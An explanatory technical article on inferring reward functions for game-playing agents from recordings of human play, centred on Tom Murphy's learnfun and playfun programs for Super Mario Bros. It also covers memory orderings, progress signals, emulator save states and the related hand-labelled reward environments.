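# Inferring reward functions for game-playing agents from observed human play

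## Games, rewards and recordings of play

Inferring a reward function from observed play means using a recording of a person playing a video game to work out what that person was trying to achieve, then expressing that goal in a form a program can use to play the game. Nobody tells the program the rules or which number is the score.

In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), Tom Murphy VII used a recording of his own play to infer a measure of how well play was going. Super Mario Bros. is a platform game in which the player's character, Mario, runs to the right, jumps over pits and enemies, and tries to reach the end of each level. The recording had about 4,000 frames, which at 60 frames a second is a little over a minute, long enough for Mario to finish the first level and enter the second. Murphy's program, learnfun, took as input the button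 presses and, for every frame, 2,048 unlabelled numbers from the console's memory. It built the measure by looking for numbers that rise as play goes on.

### States, rewards and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

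A very small platform game is enough to define the terms. The ground runs from tile 0 to a flag at tile 10, and the character moves one tile per step. The path forks at tile 4. The lower branch leads to the flag, while the upper branch is a ledge that ends at a wall after tile 7, so a character who takes it must walk back to tile 4 before going on.

The *game state* is everything that, together with the player's input, determines what the game does next. Here it is the tile number and the branch. Both are needed because pressing right at tile 7 leads to tile 8 on the lower branch and into a wall on the upper one. An *input* is whatever the player presses during one step (textbooks call it an action). A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an input or a probability for each possible input.

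A *reward function* gives a number to each step of play. Suppose the designer of the small game gives 1 for touching the flag and 0 for every other step. The agent, meaning the program that chooses the inputs, tries to maximise the *return*, which the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the input at time t. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy, written as v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s].

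With γ at 0.9 and a policy that walks back off the ledge and on to the flag, two moments of play can have the same immediate reward of 0 but different values. When the character stands on the ground at tile 5, the flag is five steps away, so the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At the end of the ledge, at tile 7, the flag is nine steps away, three back and six forward, so the value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the policy is instead "always press right", the first value stays the same and the second drops to 0, because the character pushes against the wall forever.

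The tile number is a *progress signal*, a quantity read from memory or from the screen that someone assumes will rise as the player gets closer to winning. It ranks the two moments in the wrong order, 7 against 5, but is still a decent guide over a whole successful run. Progress signals are therefore attractive, but they can mislead when used to compare individual moments.

Designers often turn such a signal into a reward by using its change from one step to the next. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a test bed of Atari games in which the reward is typically the change in score. If the reward is instead the change in tile number, a character at the end of the ledge loses 3 by walking back and needs another three steps to regain it. An agent that adds up rewards over six steps or fewer therefore finds no plan better than standing at the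 wall, while one that adds them up over seven steps turns round.

Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals. In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. But an agent rewarded only for reaching the flag gets no guidance until it has reached the flag once, perhaps by luck, and in a long game that may never happen. A progress signal guides the agent from the first step.

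### Consoles, emulators and save states

Murphy's programs play games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), whose controller has eight buttons, allowing 256 combinations in any frame. The console outputs 60.0988 frames a second, usually rounded to 60. Its general working memory is 2,048 bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Murphy points out that programmers with so little memory usually stored the critical facts of a game, such as the number of lives or the character's coordinates, at fixed locations, and his method depends on this.

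An emulator is a program that reproduces a console in software. It represents the console's memory as an array, which is 2,048 bytes for the NES, and executes the processor's instructions in order. Emulation is deterministic, so the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result. On real hardware, the contents of memory at power-on are undefined, and emulators tend to fill memory with a fixed pattern to remove this variation. Emulators can also run faster than the console. Murphy's emulator took about 500 microseconds per frame, about 33 times faster than a real NES, and the Atari emulator in the Arcade Learning Environment can reach 6,000 frames a second.

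A *save state* is a stored copy of the whole emulated machine, from which play can restart exactly. A *memory snapshot* records only the working memory at one frame. The NES game state also includes the processor's registers and 2 kilobytes of graphics memory, which NESdev Wiki's *PPU memory map* places in a separate address space. NESdev Wiki's *Sample RAM map* mentions an optional 8,192-byte chip on some cartridges. A program can use a save state to try an input, observe the result, then go back and try another.

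That convenience also makes results harder to judge. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that replays the best input sequence it has found, with occasional random departures. On the Atari game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from screen images. The experimenters then made the emulator ignore the new input and repeat the previous one a quarter of the time. The Brute fell to 308 points and DQN only to 3,123. A high score in a deterministic emulator may therefore come from a long memorised sequence that works only from one starting point.

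Besides NES games, three other test beds recur in this field:

- Atari 2600 games, mostly through the Arcade Learning Environment, run on a console with 128 bytes of memory and 18 possible inputs.
- Game Boy games run on Nintendo's handheld console and can be just as legible from the inside: Data Crystal's *Super Mario Land/RAM map* lists fixed addresses for the world, stage, score and timer.
- Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploring and building, is the odd one out, since agents such as *Game-TARS* (2025) play it with keyboard and mouse, and delays between agent and game can make exact replay unreliable.

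### What a recording contains

A *demonstration* is a recording of human play. The simplest kind stores only button presses. According to *fm2.txt*, the format description for FCEUX, the emulator that Murphy used, such a file is plain text with one line per frame and a column for each of the eight buttons. Playback starts from power-on unless the file includes a save state. TASVideos, a site devoted to speedruns made with emulator tools, compares these files to the rolls of a player piano. The file doesn't record Mario, the score or the pits, but it is potentially the most complete kind of recording, because replaying it with the right game and emulator regenerates every memory snapshot and screen image.

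Whether a recording replays correctly depends on the emulator. In a forum thread on *FM2 Movies*, one developer reports converting FM2 files for another NES emulator, where they played correctly for five minutes and then went out of sync. A tiny difference in timing or in the initial contents of memory is enough to cause this. Some methods avoid the problem by saving the full game state along the way. The technique in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) depends on these saved states because it restarts the game from states the demonstrator reached.

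A program that has memory snapshots of a game doesn't need to replay it, but the snapshots don't include labels for what each byte means. For example, Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, compiled by enthusiasts, lists a byte that is 1 when Mario faces right and 2 when he faces left, so its value increases when he turns away from the goal. Nothing in the snapshot distinguishes this increase from an increase in the score.

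Video of the screen is by far the easiest kind of recording to obtain, but it leaves out the most information. A single image does not show Mario's speed, and no image shows what lies beyond its edge. Even so, Bellemare and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a learning program trained on the Atari's 1,024 bits of memory did no better than others trained on screen images. They suggest that the images contain structure that is hard to extract from the bits.

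Video also usually lacks the player's inputs. Researchers can record both together, as in *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), a dataset of aligned video and actions from 21 games. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, use a second model to estimate the inputs in public videos. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, instead use videos in which players display a small picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a model to read the buttons from the picture, which it did correctly in 96% of frames.

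They then kept only the stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, because a model trained on everything predicted "no input" too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The filter makes sense for training a program to copy players, but it discards evidence about what players want, since standing still until an enemy has passed is also a choice.

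None of these recordings include the player's goal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe the general situation as a decision process with a set of observed behaviour in place of the reward function.

### From a recording to a move

Methods for inferring a reward function from recorded play differ widely, but they share three steps. The program extracts a signal from the recording, such as a number that tends to rise. It turns the signal into an *objective function*, a rule for judging one state or sequence better than another. Then it selects inputs that lead to better states or sequences under that rule. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the player's choices as its signal and looks for a reward function under which those choices are good.

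In the small game, the signal might be the tile number, the objective might be "prefer the higher tile", and the selection might be made by trying every input sequence up to some length. Each step can fail separately. A frame counter would pass as a signal of progress because it rises more reliably than the tile number, but it rises whatever the player does. The objective ignores the branch, and the search may stop too early, for example at six steps. Any of these mistakes can leave the character standing idle, so an investigator can't tell from bad play alone which step to repair.

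In the usual Atari experiments, people do the first two steps by hand. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports 61 supported games, and for each one someone had to locate the score in memory and work out how to detect the end of the game. Inference from observed play aims to remove this labour, or at least to replace it with a minute of playing.

### Why not copy the player?

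A program could imitate a player's inputs directly, without inferring the player's objective. The usual method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy that maximises the probability of the player's inputs in each recorded state.

Copying a demonstrator's inputs works poorly in states that the demonstrator never reached. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports a test in a Super Mario Bros. simulator, where the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program rather than a person. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The copying program sometimes ended up right against one, had no example of how to get out, and stayed there. More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. Asking the demonstrator for the correct input in the situations that the learner had reached raised the average distance to about 3,000 units on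 stages roughly 4,250 long. This method can't be used with recordings alone, because it needs a demonstrator that can supply inputs for new situations.

An objective function can still rank states that appear nowhere in the recording, and a program with an emulator can search for a way out of them, though the ranking may be poor there, as the ledge shows. Copying requires neither a guess about the player's aims nor save states, and Magne and colleagues trained a single model on their whole collection in this way. Murphy's method uses a little of both approaches. His playing program, playfun, builds candidate moves from short chunks of the human's button presses and uses the inferred objective to choose among them.

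## Finding values in game memory that rise as a player advances

Murphy's learnfun turns a recording of play into a list of weighted rules for judging which of two memory snapshots is further along. It assumes that working memory alone is enough to judge progress, so it ignores the picture and sound that a human player relies on. It also assumes that winning always consists of some value going up, such as the score, the number of lives or Mario's position in the level.

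Murphy concedes that the second assumption is a little too naive if "value" means a single byte. Super Mario Bros. stores the world number in one byte and the level number in another. When the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level byte drops from 4 to 1. The world byte rises at that point, but it stays the same throughout the four levels of each world, so a program that tracked only that byte would have no guidance during those levels.

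A lexicographic ordering compares the world number first and uses the level number only to break ties, so (2,1) comes after (1,4), just as "ba" comes after "ad" in a dictionary. This kind of ordering also handles numbers too large for one byte. When the low byte of a score rolls over from 255 to 0, the high byte goes up by one, so the pair still increases if the high byte is listed first. An ordering can also combine quantities that are unrelated in the game's code, as in one of Murphy's examples, ⟨world, lives, low byte of score⟩.

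### Valid, tight and maximal orderings

An ordering L is a list of memory locations L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ, with the most important first. The program compares two snapshots at the first listed location where they differ, and the snapshot with the larger byte there is greater. If they match at every listed location, they tie.

Suppose the recording consists of snapshots M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ. Murphy defines three properties:

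- An ordering is *valid* if it never falls from one snapshot to the next, that is, if Mᵢ ≤ Mᵢ₊₁ under L for every i.
- It is *tight* if every location in the list does some work. For each location there must be at least one pair of consecutive snapshots that agree on everything earlier in the list and in which this location rises.
- A tight valid ordering is *maximal* if no further location can go on the end without making it invalid or no longer tight.

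Validity alone is too weak a condition, because the empty list, under which all snapshots are equal, satisfies it. Requiring the longest possible list rules out the empty one but adds useless bytes. A byte that never changes can go anywhere in a list without affecting any comparison, so without the tightness condition, a maximal list would have to contain every such byte.

### How learnfun builds an ordering

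The procedure is short:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find all the pairs of consecutive snapshots that tie under the current list. At the start, every pair ties.
3. Discard any location whose value falls in one of those tied pairs.
4. Of the locations that remain, keep those that rise in at least one tied pair.
5. Pick one of these at random, put it on the end of the list and return to step 2. If there are none, stop.

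Step 2 makes the ordering lexicographic. Once the list ranks a pair of snapshots as an increase, the values at later locations can rise or fall without affecting that comparison. The level number can therefore fall when the player enters World 2, provided the world number is already in the list. Only consecutive pairs need checking, because a sequence that never falls from one snapshot to the next can't fall over a longer stretch. Even the first pass over a 4,000-frame recording needs only about eight million byte comparisons.

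Four made-up snapshots of four bytes each are enough to follow the procedure by hand:

| Snapshot | World | Level | x | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The player moves right, enters the second level, where x resets to 0, and then reaches the second world. The timer goes up by one each time.

While the list is empty, all three pairs of consecutive snapshots tie. The program rules out level because it falls from 2 to 1 between the last two snapshots, and x because it falls from 8 to 0 between the middle two. World and timer never fall, and each rises at least once, so the program picks one of them.

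Suppose the program picks world first. That settles the last pair and leaves the first two tied. Level no longer falls in any tied pair, so it is now eligible, as is the timer, but x is not because it still falls in the second pair. If the program then picks level, only the first pair remains tied. In that pair x rises from 3 to 8, so picking x breaks the tie. The result is ⟨world, level, x⟩, a good description of progress through the game.

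The program could also have picked the timer at any of those steps. If it picks the timer first, that settles all three pairs and the result is ⟨timer⟩. Picking it second gives ⟨world, timer⟩, and picking it third gives ⟨world, level, timer⟩. These three orderings and the one without the timer are the only possible results, and all four are valid, tight and maximal. If the program chooses between its two candidates with equal probability each time, half of all runs return ⟨timer⟩ and only one in eight avoids the timer. The recording gives no reason to reject the timer, because the player never stood still while it ticked.

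### Fifty orderings, then slices

A single run can produce a poor ordering even without a clock in memory. Murphy gives the example of an ordering containing only the high byte of the score, which may rise just once in the whole recording. Real players also break the validity rules. If Mario briefly backs away from an obstacle, his x position falls, and one such fall in a tied pair disqualifies it.

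The first few hundred frames are also a problem because the game is still filling memory with its starting values, so Learnfun skips everything before the first button press. In *Learnfun & Playfun* (2013), the notes he published with the code under the name Tom 7, Murphy suggests recording a few thousand frames of simple play. He says a user might also edit the start of the recording so that it contains just one frame of the Start button, and he lets the user decide whether that counts as cheating.

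Murphy prints one ordering of 43 memory locations that learnfun fitted to his entire Super Mario Bros. recording. The level number, at location 1888, comes 33rd, so it matters only when the 32 bytes before it all tie. The world number is absent, since the recording never leaves World 1. Murphy judged this a poor objective because it is flat for long spans and its smooth slopes occur during level changes, when the game ignores the player's inputs and timers are probably counting. Every ordering he fitted to the whole recording traced the same curve, although they used different locations. He suspected that they were rearrangements of bytes that change together, but he hadn't checked.

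So learnfun runs the procedure many times on different selections of snapshots:

| Snapshots used | Orderings | Snapshots per run, for 4,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| The whole recording after the first button press | 50 | Up to 4,000 |
| Each tenth of the recording | 3 per tenth | 400 |
| Every 100th frame | From each of ten starting frames | 40 |
| Every 250th frame | From each of ten starting frames | 16 |
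| Every 1,000th frame | From each of ten starting frames | 4 |

The whole-recording runs can find values that never fall, such as the score. The runs on tenths of the recording are for stretches with their own aim, such as a swimming level. The orderings from the tenths looked fairly random to Murphy, who said he couldn't vouch for them. In his graphs, most of these orderings climb for much of the recording, but many drop back to zero around frame 3,100, when Mario enters World 1-2.

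The program samples widely spaced frames to catch slow growth without local noise. With samples 100 frames apart, or about 1.7 seconds, a step back that lasts half a second usually doesn't show up. Murphy thought the orderings from every 100th frame were his best, though he judged by his intuition about what a good objective looks like. They show excellent progress over the whole recording but are very noisy from one frame to the next.

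Wider spacing also makes it more likely that values will rise from snapshot to snapshot by chance. With one snapshot per 1,000 frames, a 4,000-frame recording yields only four. Four different numbers in random order will be ascending one time in 24, and Learnfun has 2,048 bytes to search. It cannot recognise these coincidences while it builds the ordering, and relies on the next stage to reduce their influence.

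### The value fraction and the weight

That stage weights each ordering by how it behaves over the full recording, whichever slice it came from. Raw bytes aren't comparable across orderings, since one ordering may compare a single byte and another 43. Murphy therefore puts the orderings on a common scale, which he calls the *value fraction*.

For a given ordering, learnfun collects the values of the listed locations at every recorded frame, sorts them lexicographically and removes duplicates. Call the sorted list V and its length |V|. If a snapshot's values are at position i in that list, counting from 0, then

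VF(M) = i / |V|.

The lowest state in the recording has a value fraction of 0, and the highest comes just short of 1. The weight adds up all the changes in value fraction from one frame to the next:

weight = [VF(M₂) − VF(M₁)] + [VF(M₃) − VF(M₂)] + … + [VF(Mₙ) − VF(Mₙ₋₁)].

Every term except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum reduces to

weight = VF(Mₙ) − VF(M₁).

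It is simply the final value fraction minus the initial one. Learnfun sets negative weights to 0, which switches the ordering off.

In the four-snapshot example, two of the possible orderings come out like this:

| Snapshot | ⟨world, level, x⟩ | Value fraction | ⟨timer⟩ | Value fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1,3) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | (1,1,8) | 1/4 | 8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | (1,2,0) | 2/4 | 9 | 2/4 |
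| 4 | (2,1,0) | 3/4 | 10 | 3/4 |

Both weigh 3/4 − 0 = 3/4, as do the other two, and this is the most that any ordering of four snapshots can weigh. In general, the maximum for n snapshots is (n − 1)/n, which an ordering reaches by taking a new, higher value at every frame. A clock that never resets does this. If the high byte of the score rises once and stays up, it takes only two values and weighs 1/2. The weighting therefore ranks a clock above a crude measure of real progress.

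The weight does help with a different fault, which is that some orderings fit only part of the recording. An ordering that fits the first tenth but falls back to about its starting point in World 1-2 gets a weight near zero. An ordering that declines through most of the recording gets no weight.

Murphy lists several weaknesses. The weight ignores everything between the first and last frames. The value fraction ignores the size of each change, and removing duplicates hides how long a value lasted, so that 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 11 looks the same as 0, 1, 10, 11. He suggests instead measuring how far an ordering departs from a straight-line rise. That would detect orderings that change erratically in the middle of the recording, but it would do little to rule out a clock, because a clock rises steadily.

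The early code had a bug in this calculation. It started the sum one step too soon, from a nonexistent snapshot whose value fraction it took to be 0, so only the final value fraction remained after cancelling. An ordering that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 should have a weight of −0.3, which learnfun sets to 0, but the faulty code gave it 0.6. Orderings whose value fractions fell as the player advanced could therefore strongly affect what counted as progress.

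Murphy noticed the mistake only when he wrote up the method. By then he had spent about six weekends, and thousands of hours of processor time, adjusting the search because Mario kept getting stuck on a ledge in World 1-2. With the weights corrected, Mario hopped off the ledge and finished the level on the first try. Murphy now thought that a simpler search might be enough, and that he should instead improve how the method generated and weighted the orderings.

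### Values that rise whatever the player does

The repair did not remove values that rise simply because time passes. Murphy repeatedly mentions two of these, internal frame counters and the music cursor, which tracks the game's place in the tune. Under any ordering that includes one of them, waiting counts as a modest improvement. In his graphs for the puzzle game Tetris, several orderings appear to be frame counters and rise perfectly smoothly through the entire recording, including the menus.

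A single byte that counts every frame would fail the validity test on any recording longer than a little over four seconds, because it rolls over to 0 in that time. But if the game keeps a second byte that counts the rollovers, the pair ⟨high byte, low byte⟩ never falls in lexicographic order, so a two-byte clock passes the test just as a two-byte score does.

In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher* on the TASVideos forum, Patashu proposed that the program detect values that rise no matter what the player does and steadily reduce their weight, either while fitting the orderings or later, during play. If an emulator runs the example twice from a save state at snapshot 1, once with right pressed and once with nothing pressed, x reaches 8 in the first run and stays at 3 in the second, but the timer reads 8 in both.

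Patashu also noted that a counter that normally keeps rising may stop while the character is dying, so a program that had learned to ignore it would miss a useful warning. The recording may not be enough to identify such counters, since it may contain few deaths or none.

A later post in the same thread goes further, suggesting that the program form and test hypotheses about which memory addresses it can influence, and under what circumstances, before trying to win. This is a better test than watching a recording, but its result depends on how long each trial lasts. A few seconds of button presses don't change the world number unless Mario is about to finish a fourth level, so a short trial would class it as outside the player's control. Patashu's version is safer here because the world number doesn't go up by itself.

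The later post also suggests a general rule for avoiding death, which is to stay away from memory states that closely resemble earlier ones unless the character has gained a new ability. Death usually sends the character back to a checkpoint, so much of memory returns to its earlier state.

Murphy had a related idea that didn't need the human recording. Playfun would start with no objective, press buttons at random to see which bytes it could make go up, fit orderings to the results, and repeat. Clocks also go up during random play, so this would need something like Patashu's test from the start. Murphy worried more that at the beginning of a game, a program playing at random would mostly explore menus.

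### Values that fall when the player is winning

Learnfun compares bytes as unsigned numbers, from 0 to 255, and looks only for rises. Its orderings therefore cannot express the main aim of *The Karate Kid*, a fighting game, which is to lower the opponent's health. Learnfun also mishandles signed quantities, which Murphy believes include Mario's velocity. In the usual encoding, the byte 255 stands for −1, so a change from moving slowly left to moving slowly right looks like a drop from 255 to 1.

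Murphy's proposed fix attaches a separate comparison to each location, so that an ordering becomes a list of pairs (Lᵢ, <ᵢ). One location might count upwards, another downwards and a third as a signed number. He called this "a great avenue" but warned of overfitting, since most short sequences would then have some explanation. Even with only a choice between up and down at each location, a list of ten locations has 1,024 possible orderings. A program could also then mistake a countdown for progress, such as the time limit within a level of Super Mario Bros., and try to use up the time.

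Another limit is that the orderings cover only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, and Murphy jokes that a clever game author could have defeated him by hiding the important facts in a chip on the cartridge. Larger memories are a more serious obstacle. In *NES-game playing AI*, a LessWrong discussion of his programs, one commenter asks whether a measure of progress would be easy to find in the raw memory of a running copy of Doom, a much larger shooting game for personal computers. The commenter says that Doom has an obvious thing to count, but that learnfun would have to find it by itself.

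### Memory variables labelled by people

Usually, a person finds the right memory locations and writes them down instead. OpenAI's Gym Retro, a toolkit for turning old console games into reinforcement learning environments, works this way. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes two files that go with each game. A data file lists the memory locations of quantities such as the score, and a scenario file uses those quantities to define the reward and the end of an episode. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* announcement introduces a tool that helps people search for the locations.

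OpenAI's *Game Integration* guide labels the score in the game Airstriker with an address, 16712270, and a type, an unsigned four-byte number with the most significant byte first. Learnfun would have to infer the same information as an ordering of four apparently unrelated locations, with no signal that it had found the right one.

Even if a value in game memory is labelled correctly, a higher value may not be better. Nichol and colleagues built a benchmark from 58 levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog platform games. The main reward is the distance Sonic has moved to the right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed. They excluded some levels that this reward didn't suit. But in one level they kept, part of the Labyrinth Zone, the player has to go a long way left. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to go left and come back, and the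 total reward stays below its earlier peak during that time.

For some of their learning programs, they therefore gave a reward only when Sonic got further right than he had been before in that episode. This removed the penalty for backtracking and improved performance considerably. They note that this reward still gives the program no information about when to turn back.

According to *OCAtari* (2023), Anand and colleagues labelled the memory of various Atari games by disassembling their code to find where each game stores the properties of its objects. They released the results in 2019 as AtariARI. The value stored in memory often isn't enough to determine an object's position on the screen, because a game may add an offset when it draws the object. OCAtari does the extra calculations and also looks for bytes that indicate whether an object still exists.

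*HackAtari* (2024) uses such labels to alter games by writing new values into memory while the games run. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, and changing cell 21 changes how the opponent plays. Learnfun only observes memory, but editing a cell gives far better evidence about its role than watching its value rise, because it shows whether anything in the game depends on that cell.

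Hand labelling was still normal practice in 2025 and 2026. The Farama Foundation maintains Stable-Retro, the successor to Gym Retro, with the same kinds of file for each game. The January entry in its *Release Notes* (2025) lists variables that contributors added to an ice-hockey game, and its *Getting Started* page warns that the sample program fails with an error if nobody has defined a reward or scenario for the chosen game. For Atari games, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) names OCAtari and the newer JAXAtari as environments that give programs structured descriptions of the game state.

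A reward can be flawed even when the memory addresses are labelled correctly, as in a recent project on the role-playing game Pokémon Red. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) read the character's two coordinates, the map number, the number of Pokémon in the party, the battle state and a Pokémon's health from known addresses. They chose the rewards by hand, including 1 point for moving to a new tile, 10 for passing to a new map and 20 for reaching tall grass, where battles begin. In preliminary runs, the agent sometimes paced back and forth between two tiles, collecting small rewards for movement without advancing.

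Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for revisiting tiles and for repetitive button presses, and the share of episodes that they classed as loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. This drop slightly overstates the improvement, because the penalties target the same behaviour that defines a loop episode. Each penalty also adds a human judgement about what doesn't count as progress.

In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 500 test tasks from ten Game Boy games and found that many titles, especially fan-made versions, have no published memory map. They therefore check for success on the screen. A person plays each task to the moment of success and saves the contents of a small rectangle of the screen, such as the box that announces a new item. The program counts the task as done when that rectangle matches the saved image almost exactly. Ashok and colleagues read memory only in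 Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal, where the documentation is good, and even there the screen is enough to verify every task. Because they rely on the screen, they had to exclude any task whose success changes a value in memory without reliably showing anything on the screen.

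## Choosing button presses by simulating what follows

Murphy's playing program, playfun, uses the weighted orderings from learnfun to choose inputs. The simplest way to score a move is to compare the memory snapshots before and after it, and add up the weights of the orderings under which the later snapshot is greater. In Murphy's first attempt, the program chose inputs one frame at a time. It made a save state, tried each of the 256 button combinations for a single frame, restored the save state after each trial, and played the combination with the highest score.

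At best, Mario twitched in place. A single frame of input rarely affects progress by the next frame. Jumping over a pit, for example, helps only once Mario lands on the other side. Many of the 256 button combinations also make little sense. Players almost never press left and right together, Start pauses the game, and a player holds the jump button for 10 to 20 frames instead of changing buttons 60 times a second.

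Trying every longer sequence is impossible, because the number of possible sequences grows from 65,536 for two frames to about 10²⁴ for ten. An Atari joystick allows only 18 inputs, but Bellemare and colleagues calculate that looking one second ahead would still take about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps. Their exhaustive search looked only about a third of a second ahead, even though it chose an input only every five frames. They had more success with UCT, a method that simulates further along the branches that have produced good results so far. It averaged 290,700 points on Asterix, compared with 2,136 for the exhaustive search. Playfun instead limits which sequences it considers.

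### Motifs

Learnfun splits the human player's recorded inputs into ten-frame chunks, called *motifs*, and weights each one by how often it occurs. A 4,000-frame recording contains 400 chunks, and many are identical, such as those that hold right for all ten frames. Murphy admits that the choice of ten was close to arbitrary, though ten frames is near the shortest time in which a person can change buttons.

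Choosing the best-scoring motif each time worked much better than choosing single frames, but not much better than playing motifs at random in proportion to their weights. Mario avoided danger only by luck. He also failed to clear pipes, because a jump that high requires holding the button for 40 to 50 frames, or four or five motifs in a row. Scoring one motif at a time doesn't measure the benefit of the whole series.

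### Deaths that are already unavoidable

Judging a move by its immediate gain also leads Mario into situations he can't survive. When he runs towards a Goomba, a small walking enemy, he reaches a point where it is too late to stop or jump. He is still alive and moving right, so the move looks good. Even his death barely affects the orderings at first, because memory changes little until the game shows the screen between lives and returns him to a checkpoint. The program therefore has to recognise fatal situations well before the orderings show any loss.

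In Murphy's next version, the program scored each candidate state by playing several random series of motifs from it, each 300 to 500 frames long, and taking the worst result. Mario now jumped cleanly over Goombas but dithered in front of medium-sized pits. A program that only avoids danger can also do well by waiting at the start of the level until time runs out, so Murphy added the best result from another batch of random series to the score.

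This worked fairly well, but Murphy came to think both parts were mistaken. The worst series doesn't matter if the program has a better one to use instead. The best series matters only if the program can repeat it. This version discarded every series after scoring it, so the solution was to keep them.

### The main loop

Playfun maintains 40 candidate sequences of upcoming inputs, called *futures*. Each has a target length between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds, and starts out as a random series of motifs. The program then repeats these steps:

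1. Cut the first ten frames off every future. These are the candidate moves. Remove duplicates and add random motifs until there are 40.
2. For each candidate move, return to the current save state and play the ten frames. From there, play out what remains of each of the 40 futures in turn.
3. Score each of these 1,600 runs by comparing memory at its end with memory at the current state.
4. Commit to the move with the highest *optimistic score*, which counts only the futures that turned out well after that move.
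5. Give each future its own score, the sum of its results across all the moves, good and bad. Replace the worst futures and extend the rest to their target lengths with random motifs.

Suppose Mario is running towards a pit, with only two moves and three futures to consider. The numbers below are made up. Murphy doesn't give an exact formula for the optimistic score, so the table adds up the positive results.

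| Move | A: keep running right | B: jump, then run right | C: walk left | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the edge | −8 | +9 | −2 | 9 |
| Jump at once | +3 | +4 | −1 | 7 |
| Score of the future | −5 | +13 | −3 | |

Playfun makes Mario run to the edge, even though jumping at once would score higher (6 against −1) if the program added up all the results for each move. Mario dies if he then keeps running, as in future A, but the program can choose future B instead. Because the emulator is deterministic, B will produce the same good result in actual play as it did in the simulation.

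Future A has the lowest total, so it is the first to be replaced. The totals favour futures that work well after many different moves, which can conflict with the optimistic score. A future that depends on exact timing might do very well after one move and badly after the other 39, so it could determine which move is chosen and still rank among the worst futures. Murphy says a good future is guaranteed to be available in the next round, but his outline of the loop replaces the worst futures immediately after choosing a move, so the program could discard the sequence that justified its choice.

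### Replacing futures and reweighting motifs

In each round, playfun discards the five worst futures and replaces another seven poor ones with altered copies of the best. Each copy keeps the first half of the original and gets a new random ending. Because the program keeps adding random motifs to a good future, having several versions makes it more likely that one avoids a bad ending. One copy in seven also swaps left with right, up with down, A with B, and Start with Select. Murphy hoped that this would occasionally turn Mario round when he was stuck.

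After each move, the program also uses value fractions to estimate whether the game is progressing, then raises or lowers the weight of the motif that matches the move. Murphy reasoned that a computer needs different habits from a person, who tends to hesitate before obstacles.

During development, these two mechanisms sometimes filled the pool with futures that only waited. Frame counters and the music cursor make waiting look like progress, so the weight of the "press no buttons" motif kept growing. Murphy set upper and lower limits on the weights and generated five of the 40 futures without using the weights. This kept some variety in the pool, though he now suspects that the reweighting is unnecessary.

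Playfun resembles rolling horizon evolution, a family of planning methods that *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (Gaina, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) also traces to 2013. These methods improve a population of input sequences by recombining and mutating them, play the first input of the best sequence, and search again. The basic version scores each sequence by the state it leads to: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and otherwise the game score on a scale from 0 to 1. Playfun, by contrast, has to infer its measure of success, and it tests every future after every candidate move. Gaina and colleagues report that larger populations and longer sequences generally improve play, which fits Murphy's experience that more futures always seemed to help.

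### Backtracking

The main loop never reconsiders a move once it has committed to it. Murphy added *backtracking* to get Mario off the coin ledge in World 1-2. At intervals, the program returns to an earlier save state, typically several hundred frames back, and looks for a better way to play the stretch since then. It generates alternatives in four ways:

- It replaces the whole stretch with random inputs.
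- It swaps opposite buttons in parts of the stretch, plays parts backwards, or does both.
- It removes particular button presses, such as unnecessary jumps.
- It cuts out whole spans of frames.

The program keeps only the most promising alternatives, around 220 of them. To compare one with the original, let s be the earlier state, o the state that the original inputs reached, and n the state that the new inputs reach. At each step along a path, the program adds the weights of the orderings that rose and subtracts the weights of those that fell. Call the total for a path I. Let D be the result of the same calculation when it compares o directly with n. The program accepts an alternative only if

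- I(s→n) ≥ I(s→o), so the new path is at least as good as the old one;
- I(s→n) > 0, so the new path makes progress overall;
- D(o→n) > 0, so the new end state looks better than the old one.

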